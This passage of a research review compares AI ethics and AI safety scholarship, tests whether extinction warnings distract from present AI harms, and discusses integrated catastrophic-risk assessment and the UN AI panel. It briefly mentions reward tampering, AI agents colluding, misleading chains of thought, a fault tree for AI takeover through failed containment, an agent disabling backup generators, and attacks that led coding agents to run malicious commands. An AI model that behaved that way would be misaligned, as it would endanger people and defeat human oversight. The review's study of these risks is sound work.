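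| Almost only in ethics papers | Almost only in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effects of climate and environmental harm | Tampering with an agent's reward signal | Systems that people cannot interpret |
| Algorithms that manage workers | AI agents that improve themselves | Unreliable benchmarks |
| No way to challenge an automated decision | Collusion between AI agents | Weak governance |
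| Data collection without consent | Written reasoning that misrepresents how a model works | Malicious use |

Only one annotator chose the categories, so it is unknown how often another reader would have chosen different ones. An abstract may also omit a topic that the paper discusses at length. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact count for any category.

The two fields may study the same topic for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations that help them prevent the failure. Both fields also try to build human values into AI systems, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider perhaps the most striking overlap in the two fields' methods. But ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect, which safety researchers almost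 never do. Safety researchers monitor models' chains of thought, a method the ethics papers had not taken up.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the shared topics "bridging problems", which both communities need to solve even if they disagree about priorities. For example, a better way to check benchmarks could help one researcher measure discrimination and another measure a dangerous ability.

#### Are the fields becoming more alike?

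The study also used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two vectors a and b, the similarity is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between two papers' vectors is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers has risen over the years, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper.

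Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent increase, because they make scientific prose more uniform. But these tools would presumably affect both fields, so they don't easily explain a mostly one-sided change. A shift in what safety researchers study seems at least as likely a cause. Much of the older safety research concerned agents in simulated worlds, while many newer papers are about language models that the public uses. Still, the measurement can't separate style from subject, and two researchers can write similar abstracts without knowing of each other.

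### Four ways to handle the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the communities deal with the tension between them. In one, "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side. Whittaker's description of existential risk from AI as a "ghost story" is an example, because it dismisses the subject instead of disputing a particular claim. Some people on the safety side are just as dismissive, treating ethics research as too trivial to matter for humanity's future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions if the critics have done careful research, but that it often drives away newcomers and people with mixed views.

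"Disengagement" means avoiding the argument. For example, after a talk on a new training method, someone might ask the safety researcher whose values it will serve, and the researcher might reply that the talk was only about the technical side. This avoids conflict, but it leaves each side with an oversimplified view of the other, such as the belief that all safety researchers are longtermists.

In "compartmentalised coexistence", the safety and ethics communities share a venue but work separately. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which published Roytburg and Miller's paper, exists partly to bring them together. But Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, so someone could attend the whole conference and hear only one side.

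"Critical bridging" means working together on shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is an attempt at this because it connects the social harms that ethics researchers study with the catastrophes that safety researchers fear.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging. Their data show that there are shared problems to work on, but they did not test whether bridging leads to better research or policy than the alternatives. They also set aside differences in moral outlook and the influence of funders, which they acknowledge may be the main causes of the hostility. They accept that confrontation may be better when a compromise would let a company call itself safe or ethical without changing what it does.

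### AI research and the other global risks

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) mapped the wider field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents that used the term "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. Fewer than a third were suitable for the final review, partly because some authors use "existential risk" to mean something else, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient.

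Jehn and colleagues connected documents that cited the same sources, giving less weight to sources that many documents cited. A shared book adds 1/2 to the strength of the connection between two documents if only those two cite it, but 1/100 if 100 documents do. A computer program then sorted the documents into clusters, ten of which were mainly about global catastrophic or existential risk.

AI was the most prominent risk in these papers, with climate change close behind. The AI cluster shared many of its sources with the field's founding texts, whose authors were often interested in AI. The climate cluster was connected more evenly to all the others, so Jehn and colleagues suggest that climate research links ideas about global catastrophe to more general research on risk.

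Few of the pandemic papers discussed AI, and some of those that did were about present harms, such as one on how biased AI systems could worsen inequalities in health care during COVID-19. A separate cluster on biotechnology included some work on how AI and the life sciences might combine. The search predates most trials of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, so the connection between AI and pandemic research may be stronger now.

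Nuclear war did not form a cluster, although researchers have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. Most nuclear research shares no sources with this literature. The search could have missed some research on AI and nuclear weapons. A paper on AI in missile warning, for example, would not appear if it used neither of the two search terms, and specialists in military strategy may have little reason to use them. Still, the result suggests that nuclear specialists and researchers of global catastrophic risk seldom build on the same work.

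No journal covers the full breadth of the field. *Futures* mostly publishes general papers on catastrophic risk, while *AI & Society* publishes papers on AI and on how people reason about risk. About 60% of the field's publications come from authors in the United States and the United Kingdom, and a few institutes employ many of the most prolific authors.

Researchers can still change subjects quickly. In 2020 the number of new papers rose in the pandemic cluster and fell or stayed level in all the others. Jehn and colleagues think some researchers switched from other global risks to pandemics when COVID-19 arrived.

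## Does concern about AI catastrophe draw attention and money from other problems?

Critics of AI safety often say that warnings of extinction take attention and money from problems that are already hurting people. The claim became prominent in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* that the letter ignored worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. All four had worked on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized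 AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

Others soon agreed that concern about AI catastrophe draws attention from other problems. A *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that editorial. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

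Critics made this claim again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the headlines. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI poses many real risks but wrote that constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wanted urgent laws on fraud, deepfakes, copyright and AI-generated child abuse images. Ball cited the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about existential threats may obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

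The claim doesn't require anyone to be lying. Ball thinks many people who predict doom sincerely believe it, although another of Ball's articles, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story imposed by the AI industry. In the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers suggested that attention tends to gather on one subject because people and institutions have a limited amount of it and take cues from each other about where to direct it. They feared that AI extinction would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. A critic could add that extinction competes unfairly for attention, because every ordinary harm looks small beside the death of everyone. AI companies might also prefer rules about future systems to rules about the data and workers they already use.

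### Four versions of the claim

The distraction claim can refer to four different things:

- Public attention: people worry less about present harms after they hear about extinction.
- Media coverage: editors give extinction space that they would otherwise have given to present harms.
- Funding: donors give to AI safety money that would otherwise have gone to other causes.
- Lawmakers' time: legislators and officials neglect present harms while they work on catastrophe.

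Concern about AI catastrophe draws attention or money from other problems only if those problems would get more of it in a world where fewer people worried about catastrophe. A fall in their share of attention isn't enough to show this. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI in one year, 10 on extinction and the rest on present harms, and 160 the next year, 40 of them on extinction. The share on present harms falls from 90% to 75%, but the number rises from 90 to 120, and some of the additional stories may exist only because the topic of extinction got editors interested in AI.

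The word "distraction" also implies that the new subject deserves less attention than the old one. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would welcome a shift of money from other causes, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible would object to even a small shift. Researchers can measure whether attention or money moved, but judging whether the shift was good requires comparing the problems' importance, tractability and neglectedness.

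### What happens when people read about extinction?

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

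Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

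Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main questions were whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and a few would look significant by chance.

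| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
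| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one effect on immediate harms was clearly significant after the adjustment, and it was an increase. The only result that fits the distraction claim came from the second study, where the impact participants expected from immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. That fall narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a small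 distraction effect but not a large one. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Participants in the experiments could rate every risk highly, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sittings and a foundation has a limited budget. An official could rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten and still have time for only one bill. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read five headlines, while the critics are concerned about years of coverage and lobbying. The control group had presumably heard about AI extinction before the experiment, so it doesn't represent a public that has never heard the warnings.

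*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. In the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is also more cautious than the title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

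### Which warnings make people act?

Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

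Each participant answered 15 questions. In each, they picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so they saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, which the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest. The abstract says it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

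Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and one of their co-authors works for the campaign agency Blue State. Their paper argues openly for mobilising the public. They have an interest in finding a message that works, but they also say warnings of mortal danger drew them to the subject, so they probably weren't hoping for the poor result on extinction.

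The method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest scorer might still persuade many people. It also relies on people's own reports of what would move them. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

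This result bears on the distraction claim because people who had to choose put other concerns ahead of extinction. Other data from the same paper are consistent with it. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of AI had distracted people from those problems, but the survey came more than a year before the wave of coverage in autumn 2026.

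### News coverage

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that debate about a future AI escaping human control pushes aside questions about who owns data, who holds power and who profits. As evidence that catastrophe has become prominent, it lists six recent headlines, including one reporting that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. The list shows that such stories are easy to find, but not how common they are or whether other stories disappeared.

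A broader comparison suggests that present harms received the larger share of news coverage, at least until 2025. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the academic papers behind a large catalogue of AI risks. The news emphasized tangible social harms more than the papers did. Misinformation ranked seventh in the papers but was more prominent in the news, while malicious use ranked third in the papers and second in the news. The comparison was not designed to test whether stories about extinction replaced others, and it predates Coxon's resignation.

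Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after AI extinction risk first became big news in spring 2023 than in the months before. Several prominent critics of AI companies, including Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster than before. But the release of ChatGPT had already made people more interested in everything about AI. After adjusting for that general interest, when people searched more about extinction, they searched somewhat less about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other subjects showed no clear link. These correlations can't rule out other causes, and searches measure only a shallow kind of attention.

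### Lawmakers' time

American policy in 2023 gives little support to the claim that concern about AI catastrophe distracts lawmakers from other problems. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of talk about extinction, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing measures wanted both by people concerned about catastrophe and by those focused on other harms from AI.

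The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects close to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers replied that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies do the work, but if they don't, a minister who has hosted a summit can still claim to have dealt with AI.

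*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once argued that warnings about AI extinction distract from present harms, has since said publicly that this argument was wrong. Narayanan sees no sign that the warnings have weakened groups that lobby on present harms, and thinks the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order on AI, even though they are reluctant to work together.

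Neither the order nor the summit settles the question, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the warnings. A better test would be to count hearings, laws and enforcement cases on present harms over several years, and compare countries where extinction risk received much attention with those where it received little.

### Who funds what?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million by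 September 2026.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 AI safety funders, including Coefficient Giving. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Several of the 2026 figures are estimates. They include an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, for example, though the foundation said in June that it was finalising about $130 million in grants. Some money is also counted twice because these funders give through each other.

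The biggest joint commitment to the social effects of AI is Humanity AI, in which ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, lists the initiative's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security, so it covers more than AI ethics. The $500 million also excludes grants that foundations make separately. For climate change, ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates how much foundations and individuals gave to reduce emissions.

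| Field | Donors counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 13 funders | About $570 million in 2025; about $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
| AI ethics and related social issues | Ten foundations acting together | $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year |
| Biosecurity | The largest AI safety funder alone | $65 million in 2025; over $150 million by September 2026 |
| Reducing climate change | Foundations and individuals worldwide | $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion in 2024 |

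These figures exclude government spending, which matters most for climate change and biosecurity, and AI companies' own research, but they are good enough to show rough proportions. If donors gave all the AI safety money expected in 2026 to climate work instead, it would add 10% to 16% to the 2024 total. Given to AI ethics, the same money would be about 18 times the yearly Humanity AI pledge.

The funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics is even clearer in individual grants. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the Humanity AI coalition awarded $8 million to its first 12 grantees and will distribute another $10 million through an open call. The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, received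 $500,000 each.

### Would the money have gone elsewhere?

Even if there is a large funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics, AI safety took money from AI ethics only if donors would have supported AI ethics had they been less worried about catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's other main causes are global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. If its staff had never taken AI risk seriously, more of the money would probably have gone to malaria nets than to audits of hiring software.

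AI safety does compete with those causes for some funding. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it still makes "some zero-sum budget decisions". The funder tries to spend so that the last dollar in each field does about as much good as the last dollar in any other. If its budget were fixed and it raised its estimate of the value of AI safety, it would therefore move money away from malaria or animal welfare.

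But Coefficient Giving's total budget rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, an increase of at least $330 million. Its grants for AI safety, security and building up that field rose by $183 million, so its other grants must have grown too. Nearly all its funds have larger budgets in 2026, and it reports significant growth in global health and animal welfare. It could still have given those causes more if it had spent less on AI.

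Biosecurity seems to have benefited from concern about AI. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew at least fivefold between 2024 and September 2026, close to the growth expected in AI safety. Malaria prevention has also gained from the AI boom. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants free of financial interests.

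Climate funding does not appear to have fallen either. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, report that it reached $6 billion in 2024, 30% more than in 2023. The Packard Foundation confirms that this figure covers giving by foundations. The increase was about $1.4 billion, roughly eight times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. Early signs suggest that climate giving held steady or grew in 2025, but full figures are not yet available for the period when AI safety funding grew fastest.

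Government funding has fared worse. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, raised only $3.9 billion in April 2026, its lowest total in 20 years. Fewer countries contributed. Wider cuts to foreign aid are a much more plausible cause of the drop than private donors' interest in AI.

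Funding for AI ethics has grown as well. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $200,000 in 2020 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, after the risk of extinction from AI had become big news. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, and Humanity AI pledged a larger sum two years later. The warnings about extinction may even have helped by making donors notice AI, though nobody has measured that effect.

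Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its growth, and it encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries to compete for talent. It recently funded an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A researcher who takes such a job cannot spend the same hours auditing a lender or modelling an epidemic. If AI safety harms other fields, it may be by hiring their best people, a loss that would not show up in budgets.

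### Do present harms crowd out work on catastrophe?

Some people in AI safety make the opposite complaint. Yudkowsky has said that small present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. One concern is that a developer can fix a model's visible faults, such as biased answers, and appear to have made it safe. Another is that some American politicians came to associate the word "safety" with arguments about bias, which may have made them less willing to hear about loss of control.

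Funding doesn't support the reverse complaint, that concern about immediate harms draws money and attention from catastrophic AI risk. Donors give far more to AI safety than to AI ethics, and the amount they give to safety is growing quickly. The evidence on public attention supports the complaint more. News coverage leaned towards tangible harms, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that people preferred messages about jobs and children. That shows which subjects people find more compelling, but not that hearing about jobs makes them worry less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms, but their article discusses distraction only as an effect of the extinction headlines.

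Lawmakers who believe that concern about AI catastrophe distracts from other problems may spend less time on catastrophic risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee also said that it could not rule out catastrophic risks and that there were no early-warning indicators for them. Both points are good reasons to keep some officials working on the subject.

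The campaign strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend could create a similar problem. They hope that public concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the most severe risks. But a law can protect children from harmful chatbots without requiring any test for loss of control, and politicians who passed such a law might feel they had dealt with AI.

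## What would integrated research involve?

Researchers who study AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war could combine their work to different degrees. They could share data, work together on particular problems, put several risks into one model, or set up one institution to assess all of them. Closer integration generally needs more people, agreement and money.

### Four degrees of integration

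Sharing data is the cheapest form of integration. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, points out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage danger partly through incident reports. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already run public databases of AI incidents, and a few permanent staff can probably maintain one. The main requirement is common definitions. If one database counts a biased lending program as a single incident and another counts each rejected applicant separately, nobody can combine their totals. Companies hold much of the useful data but have no shared standard for releasing it without exposing their users.

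Some problems, such as unreliable benchmarks, affect both AI ethics and AI safety. Work on these bridging problems needs researchers from both fields and a measurement that both accept as evidence. An ordinary research grant can fund it, but time is probably a bigger constraint than money, because specialists have to learn enough of each other's methods to notice mistakes.

Building a model of several risks would require risk analysts, and specialists on each risk willing to put numbers on their judgements. They would have to use the same definition of catastrophe and the same period as each other, which Ord and the organisers of the 2022 tournament did not. Most of the money would go on salaries. The work would never be finished, because the estimates go out of date.

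A single institution needs all of this and also a secretariat, political support, and rules for choosing experts and settling disputes. The IPCC gives an idea of the scale, although it covers only one risk. *What Is the IPCC* puts its 2024 budget at $5.3 million, more than a quarter of it from the United States. That excludes the time of the 664 volunteer authors appointed for the current assessment. If each gave a tenth of their working time, and a full year's work is valued at $100,000, the donated time would be worth $6.6 million a year, more than the budget.

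No institution on this scale assesses all global catastrophic risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, studies them together but is tiny by comparison. The UN panel is much larger, but it covers the many effects of a single technology.

### Baum and Barrett's integrated assessment

The institute's founders set out their method in a conference paper. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, ask what the risks are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them and by how much. Because one action can affect several risks, they want analysts to answer these questions for the whole set of risks at once. They judge an action by how far it lowers the total probability of a global catastrophe for the money spent:

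cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − P₁) × X / C

Here P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, P₁ is the probability with it, C is the cost and X is the severity of a catastrophe. Since X is the same for every action, it cancels out when a funder compares two of them, so the funder doesn't have to quantify the loss of humanity's future. The drawback, as Baum and Barrett acknowledge, is that the formula treats all global catastrophes as equally bad.

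A funder with a fixed budget faces what mathematicians call the knapsack problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is $10 billion. Project A costs $6 billion and removes 0.36 percentage points of risk. Projects B and C cost $5 billion each and remove 0.28 and 0.27 points. Project A removes the most risk per dollar, but the remaining $4 billion cannot pay for either of the others. Funding B and C instead uses the whole budget and removes 0.55 points. Ranking projects individually by risk removed per dollar can therefore lead to a worse set than comparing whole sets.

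To estimate the probabilities, Baum and Barrett break each disaster into the conditions it requires. In their "fault tree" for a takeover by superintelligent AI, the system has to gain the ability to take over and then use it harmfully. It gains the ability only if superintelligence is physically possible, an early system starts to improve itself, and containment fails. It does harm only if its designers fail to give it safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and no person or other AI system deters it. Analysts can use the tree to see which condition a safety measure would change, even if they cannot say how likely that condition is. Baum and Barrett accept that any total probability they calculate this way will be very uncertain.

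Asteroid impacts are the best-understood risk, but nobody knows what a cataclysmic one would do to civilisation. Baum and Barrett describe a study that set the threshold for a cataclysm at the energy of 200 megatons of explosive, and found that an asteroid only 300 metres across could reach it. Earlier research had put the minimum size at a kilometre. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of global catastrophes the largest uncertainty in the whole field, and say that researchers have studied it less than the causes. This seems the best argument for integrated research. Whether survivors could restart farming and trade matters after an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or a pandemic, so one research programme could improve the estimates for all three.

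### A measure that lowers one risk and raises another

Baum and Barrett's example of a trade-off is whether to launch a superintelligent AI, which might prevent other catastrophes or cause one. More ordinary decisions can involve the same trade-off, such as whether governments should let AI agents run their electricity grids. The agents might repair faults and repel cyberattacks faster than people can, but they would also control something people cannot live without, and an attacker might hijack them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites tests in which attackers got widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

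The alternative is to buy spare transformers and keep manual controls, at the same cost. The figures below are invented probabilities of a global catastrophe this century.

| Cause of the catastrophe | No action | AI agents run the grid | Spare transformers and manual controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long power failure | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Loss of control over AI | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Approximate total | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

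An energy ministry that looked only at power failures would choose the AI agents, which cut that risk by 0.4 percentage points, over the transformers, which cut it by 0.3. In an integrated assessment, the transformers are the better choice because the agents' net benefit is only 0.2 points.

This conclusion depends on how much the agents would raise the risk of losing control, which nobody can measure well. If the increase were less than 0.1 points, the agents would be the better choice. The conclusion also depends on how severe each outcome would be. If loss of control were three times as bad as a power failure, because fewer people would survive it, the extra 0.2 points would count as 0.6. That is more than the agents' benefit of 0.4, so using them would be worse than doing nothing. The method cannot supply these numbers, but the ministry would at least know that it needed them.

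### All-hazards resilience

Some measures avoid this conflict because they help whatever the cause of a disaster. They build all-hazards resilience, which is a society's ability to keep working through any disaster or recover from it. Baum and Barrett describe two ways to increase it. A country can keep its economy running by holding spare capacity in supply chains and protecting critical points such as ports. It can also help people survive if the wider economy fails, by storing food and having ways to grow it locally. When a measure reduces several risks, a funder has less need to know which is biggest.

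A measure that strengthens an important system may protect it against only a few hazards. For example, shielding a power grid against solar storms would not help keep it running if its operators were ill.

| System | Helps with many causes | Helps with few |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Stores of grain; local production that needs few imports | A crop that resists one disease |
| Power | Spare transformers; local generators | Shielding against solar storms |
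| Health | Reserve staff; stocks of basic medicines | A vaccine for one virus |
| Communications | Radio networks that work without the internet | A repair for one software flaw |

The general measures would help after an AI-assisted cyberattack that cut off electricity, or a pandemic that somebody started with AI's help, because people would need the same food, power and medicine as after a disaster that didn't involve AI.

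The same measures would not help if a superintelligent AI killed everyone despite all resistance, which Baum and Barrett name as one of the few exceptions. In their fault tree, deterring the system is the last chance to prevent the catastrophe, and if that fails, there are no survivors to use the stored food.

Resilience is also of little use in a takeover that causes no shortages. An AI system, or a small group that controlled one, might seize political power without disrupting supplies of electricity or goods. Better supplies could even help the new rulers stay in power.

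AI scenarios between these extremes are harder to judge, because an AI system may adapt to people's defences. Unlike an asteroid, an AI agent with access to a power company's network might find the backup generators and disable them. Backups therefore need to be independent of the systems they replace, which means manual switches, paper records and radios. Companies have spent decades getting rid of these because they are slow and expensive.

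### The UN panel

The UN panel on AI is the largest current attempt to assess catastrophic risks and everyday harms together. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that founded the panel, calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel reviews existing research and may also issue shorter briefs. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be UN employees.

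The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divided its findings into seven domains:

- AI science and trends
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
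- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel puts catastrophe and environmental damage in the same domain, where it discusses loss of control and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure alongside electronic waste and data centres' use of energy and water. It lists bias, deception and loss of control as examples of AI behaviour that departs from human goals. It covers discrimination, surveillance and election deepfakes under human rights.

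The panel does not put these harms on a common scale or rank them. A minister can learn from its preliminary report that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. The report brings this evidence together but does not explain how to divide a budget between the two problems, so it is not the kind of assessment that Baum and Barrett propose.

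Some critics think the panel has ranked the harms anyway. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel emphasizes catastrophic risk and covers the distributed harms of existing systems much more thinly, without explaining how it chose. They are right that the explanation is missing. Their complaint about thin coverage is fair for the environment, which gets one of the six main points in its own domain. It is less convincing for human rights, because two of the seven domains are mostly about harms to people's rights, culture and children.

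Another objection is that the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who design and train those systems (Salvaggio, 2026, *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*). The panel does write elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. A definition does not have to assign blame, but the omission will matter if governments copy this one into law.

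The panel acknowledges several gaps in the evidence. It cannot say how much AI has raised the risk of a deliberately created pandemic, and it found no standard way to measure AI's environmental effects over a system's whole life. It also found little evidence that rules on AI work in practice. The panel says researchers have snapshots of harm to individuals but poorly understand how these harms add up to effects on society. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis needs evidence about how harms add up in this way.

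The largest omission came from the General Assembly, which chose in its resolution to limit the panel to non-military matters. The panel therefore cannot assess AI in nuclear command systems or the military aspects of biological weapons. Assessing all the catastrophic risks from AI would require another body or a different mandate.

### How the panel differs from the IPCC

People often compare the panel with the IPCC, but the two have very different relationships with governments.

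| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 countries | 40 experts |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | The panel members, with UN staff helping to draft |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | One year |
| Funding | UN bodies and member governments | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |

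Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, explain that line-by-line approval commits governments to the findings but brings political bargaining into a scientific summary. They also describe an older model, the UN committee on atomic radiation, from 1955. Like the AI panel, that committee assesses the science and leaves safety standards to other bodies, but it has stable funding from the regular UN budget.

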